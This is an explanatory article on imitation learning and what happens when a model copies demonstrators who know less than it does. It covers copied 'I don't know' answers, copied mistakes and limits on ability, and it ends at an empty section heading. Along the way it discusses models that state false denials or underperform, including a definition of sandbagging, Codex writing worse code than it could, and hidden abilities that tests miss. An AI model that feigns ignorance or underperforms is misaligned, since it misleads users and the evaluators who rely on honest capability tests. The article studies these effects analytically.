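# Imitating demonstrators who know less than the learner: copied ignorance and limits on ability

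## Learning by copying, and what happens when the copier knows more

Imitation learning trains a model (the learner) to do a task from records of a person or another model (the demonstrator) doing it. Engineers have used it to teach cars to steer and robots to handle objects, and language models learn mostly by imitating text. The method raises few puzzles when the demonstrator is an expert and the learner a novice. But a large language model trained on much of the internet can know more chemistry, or more Portuguese, than the person whose example answers it later copies. If it copied that person faithfully, it would say "I don't know" where the person would, repeat the person's mistakes and perform no better. Researchers disagree about whether this happens in practice, how far it limits what models can do, and whether anyone should try to undo it.

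### How copying works

Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a model to give high probability to what the demonstrator did in each situation. *Foundation Models for Decision Making* (2023) credits the method to work by Pomerleau in 1989. The training data are pairs of a situation and the action the demonstrator took in it. For a self-driving car, the situation might be a camera image and the action a turn of the wheel. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes language models in the same terms, with the prompt plus the text so far as the situation and the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one, as the action. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) treats next-token prediction, the standard way of training language models, as a special case of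 behavioural cloning.

Training adjusts the learner so as to lower a penalty, or loss, which for choices among words is the cross-entropy:

$$L(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[-\log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the set of records, $s$ is a situation, $a$ is what the demonstrator did there, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability the learner gave to that action. The loss is the average of the negative logarithm of this probability over all the records. It is zero if the learner gave probability 1 to every recorded action, and it grows without limit as the probability of any recorded action approaches zero.

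This loss favours matching the demonstrators over giving the right answer. Suppose that seven in ten demonstrators, asked for the capital of Kazakhstan, say "I don't know", and the other three say "Astana". A learner that gives those replies probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61, using natural logarithms. A learner that gives "Astana" 0.95 and "I don't know" 0.05 is far more useful to someone who wants the answer, but its average loss is 2.11. The loss is calculated from the demonstrators' replies, without reference to the right answer. Rohatgi and colleagues restate a proof that, if the learner is flexible enough to represent the demonstrator's behaviour exactly, enough records will bring its outputs as close to the demonstrator's as one likes. The formal argument for copied ignorance starts from this result. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*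 (2025), a textbook, states that the method assumes the expert acts optimally, but the loss does not show whether that is true.

### The order of training

A language model usually goes through cloning twice. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every training step for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The first round of cloning is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and other text. Shorter runs follow on selected material such as mathematics, code and long documents. The resulting base model can continue text but has had little practice as an assistant. The second round is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the base model by behavioural cloning on example answers. The model then learns to prefer the better of two answers before it goes through reinforcement learning, which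 trains it on scores given to its own outputs, with no example to copy. A program might score a solution to a mathematics problem by checking whether it is right.

The pretraining stages of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 47 days, and the later stages took about nine. The order of the stages is a convention, and the same team released a variant that goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes the same broad sequence of pretraining followed by post-training and fine-tuning.

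The demonstrators change from one stage of training to the next. In pretraining, they are everyone who wrote the training text, including both chemists and students who failed chemistry. In fine-tuning, they are a much smaller group of hired writers or other models, whose examples teach the learner to speak as one assistant. Reinforcement learning has no demonstrator.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, describes an influential view that a model learns what it knows in pretraining, and that the later stages mainly teach it a format and a style. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) found some support for this view in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, where their model learned examples with unfamiliar facts much more slowly during fine-tuning than examples with facts it already knew. If this view is roughly right, one would expect the problems of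 imitating a less knowledgeable demonstrator to arise in fine-tuning, because by then the model has learned from trillions of tokens, far more text than the person writing its example answers has read.

### What it means for a model to know something

A language model picks each token at random, weighted by probability, so it can answer the same question differently on different tries. Researchers therefore count a model as knowing an answer if it answers correctly across repeated samples. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, drew ten answers to each trivia question and counted the answer as known only if all ten were right. Choosing a lower threshold would move many questions from "unknown" to "known".

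Gekhman and colleagues used a graded scale instead. They put each question to a Google base model under ten different prompts, and for each prompt took the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. The most likely answer was right under all ten prompts for 24% of questions, and no answer was right for 36%. The remaining 40% lay in between, which is a good reason to distrust any sharp line between knowing and not knowing.

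The wording of a question also affects whether a model answers correctly. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) call knowledge accessible if any equivalent phrasing, instruction or sampling setting gets the right answer out of the model. They found that the resulting labels stabilize at about ten paraphrases. This test is much looser than requiring ten correct answers out of ten. A model could pass it by luck on a yes-or-no question, so the stricter test is the safer basis for saying that a model denied something it knew.

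Behavioural tests of either kind can also miss information in a model's internal states. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier on the internal states of three models to judge whether a candidate answer was correct. For 9% of questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Laubrock found a similar gap in six models asked whether a German text came from a person or an AI. Classifiers reading the models' internal states separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. It is debatable whether information that only an outside classifier can extract should count as the model's knowledge, but failing the repeated-sample test does not show that a model is ignorant.

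### Calibration and abstention

A model is calibrated if its expressed confidence matches how often it is right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the example of a model that always reports a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time, which makes it perfectly calibrated but not especially accurate. They also point out that a model can express confidence through the probabilities it gives to words, through what it says ("I am 80% sure"), or through behaviour such as hedging and refusing, and that it can do well on one of these and badly on another.

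Pretraining tends to produce calibrated models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues explain why in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). If a model's high-probability outputs were systematically too probable, scaling down their probabilities would lower the cross-entropy loss, so completed training should already have corrected the error. Anthropic researchers had earlier found, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), that larger models are well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in the right format.

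Cross-entropy pushes the model towards the right probabilities for *what the writer will put next*. Where writers are mostly correct, those are close to the probabilities of being correct. Where the writer knows less than the model, the two sets of probabilities differ. For example, a model could predict with perfect calibration that a demonstrator will say "I don't know", and the user would learn nothing from its reply about the model's own chance of being right.

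The later stages of training also affect calibration, which makes the evidence harder to interpret. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning significantly degrade calibration, and Anthropic reports a "surprising number of cases" in which Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) attributes the damage to reinforcement learning and finds that supervised fine-tuning can repair it. But on its trivia and mathematics tasks, the example answers were the model's own correct ones, so the demonstrator knew exactly what the learner knew, which is the one case in which copying should not harm calibration.

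Abstention is declining to answer a question by saying that one does not know. *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of this behaviour, also counts "I am not sure" and "I can't say" as abstention, but not a plain answer without caveats. A model may also decline for reasons unrelated to what it knows. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey, treats low confidence, questions that have no answer, and requests that conflict with human values as separate reasons to abstain.

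Kalai and colleagues propose stating how confident a model should be before it answers rather than abstains. If a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses nine points, then answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% confident. On an ordinary exam a wrong answer loses nothing, so guessing always raises the expected score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know".

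The opposite fault is over-abstention, where a model declines to answer questions it can answer correctly. Copying a poorly informed demonstrator is one possible cause, but there are others. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, found that adding an extra option to a question can make models say they can't answer it, even though the correct answer is still present in their reasoning and internal states. A single unwarranted "I don't know" is therefore weak evidence that the demonstrator is at fault, and establishing the cause requires comparing models trained on different demonstrators.

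### The trainee at the garden centre

Suppose a garden centre hires a trainee with a degree in botany and judges her only by how closely her answers match those of an experienced colleague. A customer brings in a rose leaf full of holes. The colleague never learned about insects and would say he doesn't know the cause. The trainee recognises sawfly larvae damage, but says she doesn't know either. This is copied ignorance, which means saying "I don't know", or acting as if one did not know, because the demonstrator did not know. Some writers call it learned feigned ignorance. The trainee has told the customer nothing false about roses, but she has misrepresented what she knows.

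Another customer wants blue hydrangeas. The trainee recommends lime because the colleague always does, but lime turns them pink. This time the falsehood is about hydrangeas, and the trainee states it with full confidence, so the customer is less likely to catch it. Language models have many opportunities to copy errors in this way. Kalai and colleagues note that large training collections contain numerous factual errors, which base models may reproduce.

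Over a whole season, the colleague correctly diagnoses six sick plants in ten, and the trainee could diagnose nine. If she copies him well, she will get about six right. This is the capability cap, the limit that pure imitation sets on performance, at or near the demonstrators' level. Her individual answers may all look normal, so her employer will notice the loss only by finding out some other way that she could diagnose nine. Liu's course notes in *Imitation Learning* state the standard position that behavioural cloning "cannot reliably improve beyond the demonstrator".

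*Know When You're Wrong* shows that copying can make a model less accurate. Fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the solutions supplied with a set of school mathematics problems cut its accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while fine-tuning it on its own correct solutions raised its accuracy to 94.6%. The supplied solutions are terse, so the drop may be due as much to their style as to any lack of skill in the people who wrote them.

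The trainee can have some of the three failings without the others. She might avoid her colleague's careless mistakes, and so do better than he does on average, but still claim not to know about insects.

The demonstrator can also know more than the learner. The learner then sees confident answers to questions it cannot answer, and it learns to guess. Gekhman and colleagues found in 2024 experiments that the more unfamiliar facts a model learned during fine-tuning, the more often it made mistakes on facts it had known before.

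### Where the disagreements lie

One view is that copied ignorance and the limit on ability both result from the training loss, and that better imitation only makes them worse. A rival view is that a model trained on many people can outperform each of them, because it can combine what they know and leave out mistakes that only some of them make. People also disagree about whether to keep the limit as a safeguard or train past it.

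Much of this depends on questions of fact. One is whether fine-tuning on other people's "I don't know" teaches a model to deny what it knows, or to abstain when it is itself unsure. Another is whether an assistant draws on everything the model has learned, or only on what its persona, the character in whose voice the model answers, would plausibly know. A third is whether a model retains abilities that the copied behaviour doesn't use, so that elicitation, meaning prompting or training a model to show an ability it has, can bring them back. The answers affect whether a copied "I don't know" is dishonest, and whether it counts as sandbagging, in which a model does worse than it can in order to achieve something.

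## The case that copying hides knowledge and limits ability

A person's recorded answers reflect what that person knows, and behavioural cloning does not adjust for a learner that knows something different. Leo Gao (2021) concluded in *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* that a learner will be underconfident if it knows more than its demonstrator and overconfident if it knows less. The same model can be underconfident on some subjects and overconfident on others. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in a 2023 talk, and the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg soon wrote it up at greater length. Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment, had earlier reached a related conclusion by thinking about robots.

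Gao, Schulman and Goldberg worried more about learners that know too little and invent facts than about copied ignorance, and Christiano mainly wanted to know whether imitation could make AI safe. Gao gives one paragraph to the learner that knows more than its demonstrators, and Goldberg gives it half a sentence. The case is stronger than this brief treatment suggests, because it can be derived from the training loss in a few lines.

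### Why the best copy ignores what only the learner knows

Let $x$ stand for everything the demonstrator acts on: the question, and whatever the demonstrator knows that bears on it. The demonstrator gives reply $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid x)$. The learner has $x$ and also $z$, some knowledge that the demonstrator lacks. Training looks for the learner's probabilities, $q(a \mid x,z)$, that make the average loss as low as possible. For any one combination of $x$ and $z$, that loss splits into two parts:

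$$\mathbb{E}_{a}\left[-\log q(a\mid x,z)\right]=H\big(P(\cdot\mid x,z)\big)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid x,z)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x,z)\big)$$

Here $P(\cdot \mid x,z)$ is the real distribution of the demonstrator's replies in that situation. The entropy $H$ measures how unpredictable those replies are, and no learner can reduce it. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the learner's probabilities are from the real ones. It is never negative and is zero only when the two match exactly, so the best-fitting learner has $q(a \mid x,z) = P(a \mid x,z)$. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey aimed mainly at robotics, treats it as well known that maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations is the same as minimising the KL divergence.

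One step remains. The demonstrator could not use $z$, so for a given $x$ the reply does not depend on it, and $P(a \mid x,z) = \pi(a \mid x)$. Putting the two results together gives

$$q^{*}(a\mid x,z)=\pi(a\mid x)$$

and $z$ has dropped out. Suppose the demonstrator reads no Portuguese and, shown a Portuguese medicine label, says "I don't know what this means" 98% of the time. A learner that reads Portuguese fluently will, if it is the best possible copy, say the same thing 98% of the time. More data and a larger model only bring it closer to 98%.

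The derivation removes only knowledge that doesn't help predict what the demonstrator will do. If three in ten demonstrators will name the capital of Kazakhstan, the learner needs to know that the capital is Astana to predict what those three will write. The derivation also assumes that the learner can see all of $x$, including what the demonstrator knows. A real language model sees only the question and has to infer from it what the writer is likely to know. The model's own knowledge is then useful evidence about the writer's, because facts that are common on the web tend to be familiar to both. A learner might therefore abstain partly according to what it knows itself.

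The definitions of imitation learning give little help with such cases. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) defines the demonstrators as "proficient agents" and the goal as replicating their behaviour. The 2018 survey is more helpful. It notes that a robot may record a scene more accurately and at a higher rate than the person teaching it, and that a person who sees only part of the situation may give demonstrations that are poor for the robot to follow.

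### When the demonstrator knows more

The result is quite different when the demonstrator has the extra knowledge. Gao writes it as

$$P(x)=\sum_{h}P(x\mid h)\,P(h)$$

where $x$ is now what the demonstrator wrote, and $h$ is something the demonstrator knew and the learner does not. The learner cannot make its reply depend on $h$. The best it can do is average over everything $h$ might have been, weighted by how likely each possibility is. Drawing a reply from that average has the same effect as picking one possible $h$ at random and then writing like a person who really knew it. In other words, the learner guesses and then shows the confidence of someone who has looked the answer up. A copy leaves out information that only the learner has, and makes up information that only the demonstrator had.

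*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) shows the same averaging in a toy world. An agent starts in the middle of a line of squares, and the goal is at one end. The teacher can see the whole line and walks straight to the goal. The student can see only a square or so in each direction. Until an end of the line comes into view, the student doesn't know which way the teacher would go, so the best imitation is to step left or right with equal probability. On a line running from −10 to 10, with a view of one square each way, a student that does this needs about 91 steps on average, while the teacher needs 10. A student that walked to one end and turned back if the goal wasn't there would need 19 on average, but the teacher never demonstrates this search because it can already see the goal.

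Schulman's example is closer to everyday use of a chatbot. According to the technology news site The Decoder, Schulman said in the talk that a language model contains a kind of graph of facts, and that fine-tuning teaches it a function that turns those facts into words. If a model knows the genre of Star Wars, training it to answer "Sci-Fi" when asked for the genre teaches it to state what it knows. But training it to answer "Solo" when asked for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo teaches it to produce a plausible title if it doesn't know the real one. Schulman added that the wrong answers in fine-tuning data can also cause a model to withhold information. Training a model to say "I don't know" to a question it could have answered would presumably have this effect.

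One reader of Goldberg's *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023) objected to the argument about invented facts, saying that training which adjusts all of a model's weights can also store the new fact, so the model will know it next time. Another pointed to results for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, in which the model trained with supervised fine-tuning invented fewer facts than either the base model or the one trained with reinforcement learning. A third replied that supervised fine-tuning had this advantage over reinforcement learning only for the largest model. Experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, in which learning unfamiliar facts led to more mistakes on familiar ones, give Schulman some support, but the size of the effect depends on how the training is done.

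These objections apply less to copied ignorance. A model may be able to store a fact such as "Solo" when it sees it in training, but "I don't know" contains no fact to store, so training on it can teach the model only when to give that answer.

### Needless questions and needless calculators

Gao's account of the well-informed learner covers actions as well as answers. A person who lacks information will often look for it, and a faithful copy will look for it too, whether or not it needs to. The copy then discards what it finds or already knew, so its decision is no better than the person's. For example, a model copying a repair shop's support staff might ask every customer for a serial number because the staff needed it to identify the appliance. If the model could already identify the appliance from the customer's photograph, the question would waste the customer's time, and the model would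 still recommend the same repair as the staff.

In another of Gao's examples, a person and a model have the same information, but the model is better at working out what follows from it. Both face the same sums and can use a calculator for a small penalty. Suppose a right answer earns ten points and using the calculator loses one. A person who gets 70% of the sums right unaided expects seven points without the calculator and nine with it, so the person uses it. A model that gets 99% right unaided expects 9.9 points without the calculator, so it should not use it. If it copies the person, it uses the calculator every time and gives up 0.9 points per sum. Gao's point is that a difference in reasoning ability has the same effect as a difference in information. This matters because adding background to the prompt can close a gap in information but not a gap in reasoning.

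Gao judges this direction to be generally less dangerous than the overconfident one. This seems right for a single answer, because a person who hears "I don't know" can ask someone else, whereas a person who hears an invented drug dose may take it. But Gao also says that this direction can mislead people about a model's abilities by making the model look less knowledgeable than it is, and that the wasted resources are a reason to avoid it. Developers decide what a model may safely be used for partly by testing what it can do, so an error in those tests could affect many decisions at once. Gao says the worst feature of the overconfident case is that it "fails silently", but a false "I don't know" is, if anything, harder to notice, because people have learned to find that reply reassuring.

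### One hundred questions

A small example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the people who provide the training examples know the answers to 40 out of 100 questions, and the model knows 80, including those 40. The people answer the questions they know and say "I don't know" to the rest.

If a model knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions and perfectly copies demonstrators who know 40 of them, it will answer those 40 correctly and say "I don't know" to the other 60. It knows the answers to 40 of those 60, so two-thirds of its denials are false, and it scores 40% when it could have scored 80%. An examiner who takes the denials at face value will conclude that the model knows exactly as much as its demonstrators, and will find nothing suspicious, because the model never gives a wrong answer.

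The results are worse if the people also know things that the model does not. Suppose the model still knows the answers to 80 questions but shares only 30 with the people. The copy then gives 30 right answers and guesses confidently at the 10 questions that only the people could answer. It responds "I don't know" to the other 60, and 50 of those denials are false. This is Gao's mixed case, in which the same model is overconfident on some questions and underconfident on others. Training the model to be more cautious on every question would reduce the guesses but increase the false denials.

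The example treats the people as one demonstrator with one set of gaps. Real training data come from many people who know different things, and the case that a copier can surpass its demonstrators starts from this fact.

### Copied mistakes

The derivation doesn't require the demonstrator to reply "I don't know". If demonstrators are confidently wrong, the best copy is confidently wrong equally often. At first, this was the part of the argument that researchers could test most easily.

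Codex, an OpenAI model trained on public computer code, is an early example. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that when a user's program contained subtle mistakes, Codex might continue it with code that looked good but was wrong, even when it was able to do better. Programs that contain mistakes tend to continue with more of them, so Codex was predicting accurately. The paper calls a model misaligned, rather than incompetent, if it is capable of doing what the user wants but "chooses" not to, and Codex's bad code fit that definition. The trend across model sizes suggested that larger models would do this more.

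Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), in *TruthfulQA*, looked for the same thing in general knowledge. They wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception, and coined the term *imitative falsehood* for a false answer that is likely given the training text. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person. Larger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model explained what a mirror is, and the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues had thrown out many questions that the largest GPT-3 model answered correctly, which might have made large models look bad for reasons unrelated to imitation. But larger models did better on similarly worded questions that involved no misconception.

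The scoring in that test also shows how easily copied ignorance can go unnoticed. Lin and colleagues counted "I don't know" and "No comment" as truthful, even where the model could be said to know the answer, so a model that gave only these replies would be perfectly truthful by their definition. Detecting such a model requires their separate score for how informative the answers were.

At least one later result counts against the prediction that larger models would copy more mistakes. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a public contest to find tasks on which larger models did worse. One winning task used a form of argument called modus tollens: if John has a pet, then John has a dog; John doesn't have a dog; therefore John doesn't have a pet. The argument is valid, but people often get it wrong. In most families of models, the small ones accepted it nearly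 every time and the large ones rejected it nearly every time. This could mean that the large models had learned a human error, but "Yes" was the right answer to every question, so a general leaning towards "Yes" or "No" would produce the same extreme scores. GPT-4, tested after the contest closed, got almost every question right, both before and after its later training.

GPT-4's success is consistent with the derivation, in which the best copy matches what people would write *in that situation*. A logic exercise with numbered statements and a question at the end looks like a textbook, and textbooks mostly print correct answers. A better predictor can recognise this and answer as a textbook would. If so, the amount of human error that a model copies depends on whose writing the prompt resembles, and we cannot infer it from how often people in general make the mistake.

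### When the copy is worse than the demonstrator

So far the cap on ability has been the demonstrator's own level. In *Against mimicry*, an essay on Arbital, Christiano argues that the cap can be much lower when the learner's abilities differ in kind from the demonstrator's. He considers a "copycat" agent that predicts what its user would do and does that. In his example, a person teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person stacks them in about three seconds in 95% of trials, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can also stack the blocks, but it takes ten seconds. It can knock them over just as the person does.

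By many natural measures of similarity, the best way for the robot to imitate the person is to fail every time. A robot that always fails does the same thing as the person in 5% of trials. A robot that always succeeds slowly never does, because the person never stacks slowly. The cross-entropy loss gives the same verdict. Suppose that the robot can give fast stacking no more than some tiny probability $\varepsilon$. Its loss is then

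$$-0.95\log\varepsilon-0.05\log q(\text{fail})$$

and since the first term is fixed, the loss is lowest when all the remaining probability goes to failing. Slow stacking, which is what the person actually wants, does not appear in the formula at all.

A richer learning method may not avoid this. Another of Christiano's essays, Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, examines a method that trains a classifier to tell the expert's play from the learner's, and trains the learner to fool the classifier. Christiano notes that a learner trained this way can never outperform the expert and will reproduce the expert's quirks. It can also do far worse than the expert. Suppose that the expert in a video game sometimes collects a star and the learner cannot work out how. The classifier may come to treat collecting a star as a sign of a human player. The learner will then go after stars and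 may end up with very few points, even if it could have matched the expert's score by other means.

Christiano proposed that the expert should meet the learner halfway by doing the task in a way the learner can copy. The person stacking blocks would slow down, and the game player would leave the stars alone. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* calls what the learner could then achieve the "intersection" of its abilities and the expert's. Christiano warns that this intersection may be much weaker than either of them alone. If the person can only walk and the robot can only crawl, a robot limited to the intersection cannot move at all. For an AI system that is superhuman at some things and clumsy at others, the intersection looks like a more realistic cap than the demonstrator's level.

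Christiano allows that imitation could take a learner beyond human level. People can use AI tools while they record their demonstrations, and a learner that copies a person with such tools may far exceed what the person could do unaided. The demonstrator's ability still limits the learner, but that limit is now higher. There is a theorem that a plain copy never beats the best of its demonstrators, so anyone who argues that a learner can surpass them has to explain why the theorem doesn't apply. Christiano thinks the more serious problem with mimicry is that copying someone exactly is often harder than doing the job another way.

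The block-stacking example fits a robot better than a chatbot, because a language model can reproduce almost any sentence that a person can type. But some replies depend on knowledge or reasoning that the model lacks. "I don't know" is the equivalent of the collapsing pile, because any model can produce it perfectly, whatever the question.

### Nobody can see what the model knows

Goldberg explains that it is difficult to write better examples, with "I don't know" only where the model is ignorant, because trainers usually don't know which facts the model has. This difficulty arises for what Goldberg calls knowledge-seeking questions, where the user wants a true answer from the model's own memory. It largely disappears when the answer is in a text supplied with the question, or when the user wants a story. A trainer can teach a model to refuse certain kinds of questions, such as all questions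 about people, but Goldberg regards this as a very weak proxy for abstaining when it doesn't know.

Replacing the human demonstrators with another model does not help much. Around the time of Goldberg's note, many developers were fine-tuning publicly available models on ChatGPT's answers. The Decoder reports Schulman's prediction that the smaller models would learn to follow instructions this way but would also make up more facts. Goldberg adds that the publicly available model probably knows a different set of facts from the OpenAI model, so it may also learn to abstain on questions that it could answer and the OpenAI model could not. Developers now often use larger models to train smaller ones, which mostly reverses the 100-question example because the demonstrator knows more than the learner. But a specialised model can easily know more about its subject than the general model that writes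 its training examples.

Gao, Schulman and Goldberg all suggest reinforcement learning as a remedy, because it scores a model's own answers. Goldberg concedes that this training might be hard to start. If a model never says "I don't know", the trainer can't reward it for doing so, so the model may first need to imitate some examples of abstention. Goldberg also worries that either reinforcement learning or imitation could lead a model to abstain too often.

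### Three rules a learner could take from the same examples

So far the argument has assumed that the learner copies perfectly. Real fine-tuning uses a limited number of examples, and a model has to generalise from them to new questions. From a set of examples in which some questions have answers and others have "I don't know", it could pick up at least three rules:

- abstain where the demonstrator would not know;
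- abstain where I do not know;
- abstain at a fixed rate, whatever the question.

Only the rule based on the demonstrator's knowledge is copied ignorance in the full sense. The rule based on the learner's own knowledge is what a user would want. A fixed rate is ignorance of a sort that corresponds to nobody's knowledge. Applied to the 100 questions above, with the people abstaining on 60 of them, the rules lead to very different results:

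| The learner abstains | Right answers | Wrong answers | True "I don't know" | False "I don't know" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| where the demonstrator would not know | 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 | 0.01 |
| where it does not know itself | 80 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 1.85 |
| on 60% of questions, at random | 32 | 8 | 12 | 48 | 0.67 |

The loss measures how well each learner predicts the people's replies. A learner that follows either of the knowledge-based rules is given a 1% chance of the opposite reply, and guesses at unknown questions count as wrong. The honest learner, which reports its own knowledge accurately, has by far the highest loss because it gives only a 1% probability to each of the 40 denials that it could have contradicted. A learner that abstains at random predicts the people's replies better.

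Suppose the learner can tell whether it knows the answer to a question, but not whether the people do. The people answered half of the 80 questions that it knows and none of the other 20. Its best strategy is then to abstain on all 20 and on a random half of the 80, for an average loss of 0.55. It still makes 40 false denials, as many as the perfect copy, but they are spread over easy and hard questions alike. So a learner can end up denying what it knows without a detailed picture of what its demonstrators know, as long as they often say "I don't know" to questions like the ones it can answer.

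This depends on the training set containing questions that the model knows and the people do not. If it contains none, abstaining where the people are ignorant and abstaining where the model is ignorant fit the examples equally well. For example, if the training set has 30 questions that both the people and the model know and 15 that neither knows, both rules predict every reply correctly, and further training on those 45 questions cannot separate them. (Abstaining at a fixed rate could still be told apart from these rules, because it would have a loss of 0.64.) The two rules give different replies only when a user later asks one of the 40 questions that the model knows and the people did not.

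The outcome depends on whether the model more easily learns to say "I don't know" when it lacks the answer itself or when the demonstrator would lack it. There is some reason to expect the former, because a model's internal states differ between familiar and unfamiliar questions on any subject, while the demonstrator's ignorance has to be inferred. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) found that when a model faces a question outside its knowledge, its answers tend to resemble the replies attached to the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. If those replies were "I don't know", the model would probably abstain on unfamiliar questions in general. This finding does not establish what the model would do with a familiar question of a kind that had usually received that reply. If the demonstrator's gaps follow a visible pattern, such as never knowing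 anything about insects, the model can copy them using only the topic of the question.

A fixed rate is hard to rule out when the abstentions follow no pattern the learner can detect. Tired annotators might write "I don't know" on one question in ten, regardless of difficulty, to get through the day's work. No rule based on anyone's knowledge would predict those replies better than a flat 10% rate. Counting abstentions after training would not show which rule the learner had adopted, because on the 100 questions, a learner that copies the people's gaps and a learner that abstains at random both say "I don't know" 60 times.

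Developers can avoid the ambiguity by choosing examples to suit the model. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) describes a method that first uses repeated sampling to estimate how well a model knows each answer. Fine-tuning then gives more weight to what the model knows well, and teaches it to produce a special "I don't know" marker where its knowledge is insufficient. Because the "I don't know" examples now match the learner's own ignorance, it no longer matters whether the learner attributes that ignorance to itself or to the demonstrator. However, developers have to test the model on every training question, and again whenever the base model changes. The method also doesn't help with text that people have already written, which reflects the gaps in their own knowledge.

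To find out which rule a model has learned from other people's abstentions, an experimenter needs to fine-tune it on questions that it reliably answered correctly beforehand but to which the demonstrators said "I don't know". The experimenter then tests the model on new questions of the same kind. If it abstains on questions it used to get right, and does so more often than a model fine-tuned to abstain only on questions it couldn't answer, it has learned to abstain even when it knows the answer.

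## The case that a copier can surpass the people it copies

A perfect copy of one person performs exactly as well as that person. But language models copy millions of people, never copy them perfectly, and don't have to give each reply as often as those people did. Each of these differences gives a model a chance to do better than the people it copies. They help a good deal with copied mistakes but much less with copied ignorance.

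### Predicting people can be harder than being one of them

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting all the text on the internet can take more ability than the people who wrote it had. Suppose a web page lists the products of pairs of prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The person who made the list only had to choose primes and multiply them. A model that reads the product first has to factor it to predict the primes, which is far harder. Much other text is also harder to predict than to write. Scientists write up their results after running the experiment, but a model has to predict the results from the description of the method. A person can spend an hour writing a rap verse that the model has to predict on the fly.

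Yudkowsky extends the argument to mistakes. Someone who could predict exactly which mistakes you will make would have to know you very well, and might make none of them in their own work. An actress with this skill would make your mistakes while playing you on stage, and the audience would learn nothing about her own ability.

Several readers objected to a stronger claim in the essay, that the training task is harder than being an actual human. In the comments, Yudkowsky endorsed a milder reading, that human-level ability does not earn the best possible score at prediction, just as it does not at chess or at calculating the digits of pi. A reader who reviewed the essay in 2024 still disliked the original wording, arguing that being human has no top score either, since a more intelligent person does it better. Even on the milder claim, a model's loss can keep falling after the model passes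 human ability, so the training objective gives no reason for its ability to stop there. A given model may still not get that far, and the essay concedes that GPT models would not manage to factor large numbers.

The argument so far concerns what a model can work out, not what it will write. With the list of primes, greater ability does show in the output, because a perfect predictor would write factors that the list's author could not have found from the product alone. The author already knew the factors before the text revealed them, while the model had to work them out. When the author knows less than the model, the best copy repeats the author's mistake or "I don't know", as the actress would. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect hidden ability, but no reason to expect that ordinary copying will reveal it.

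### Clones that flew more smoothly than their pilots

Engineers had seen copies outdo their demonstrators decades earlier. Bain and Sammut (2001), in *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning*, describe a 1992 experiment in which three people each flew a simulated aircraft 30 times, following a flight plan from take-off through several turns to a landing. The simulator logged up to 1,000 control movements per flight, about 90,000 in all. A learning program then built separate decision trees for each pilot and each stage of the flight. A decision tree applies a chain of tests to readings such as altitude and airspeed to choose an action.

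The pilots had made many pointless movements, some because they were inconsistent and others to correct for lapses of attention, but the trees flew very smoothly. Bain and Sammut call this the *clean-up effect* and credit Michie, Bain and Hayes-Michie with finding it in 1990. They think the cause was pruning, which removes branches that are based on too few examples. The experimenters increased the pruning until a tree could no longer control the plane, then kept the smallest tree that could still control it.

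A decision tree groups recorded moments that look alike and takes the most common action in each group. This leaves out a stray jerk of the stick, because the pilot usually did something else in similar moments. The tree would still copy a habitual fault, so the clean-up effect should remove only a pilot's occasional mistakes.

*Qualitative Reconstruction of Control Skill* (Bratko, 1997) reviewed cloning experiments in pole balancing, flying, crane driving and electrical discharge machining. Clones had occasionally surpassed the operator in all four tasks. But a given set of records did not reliably produce a working clone, and clones coped badly when the task changed. A clone could also succeed without closely resembling its demonstrator. When one student used a learning program to clone his own pole balancing, the clone reversed the direction of its push about five times as often as he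 did.

### Chess models rated above every player they copied

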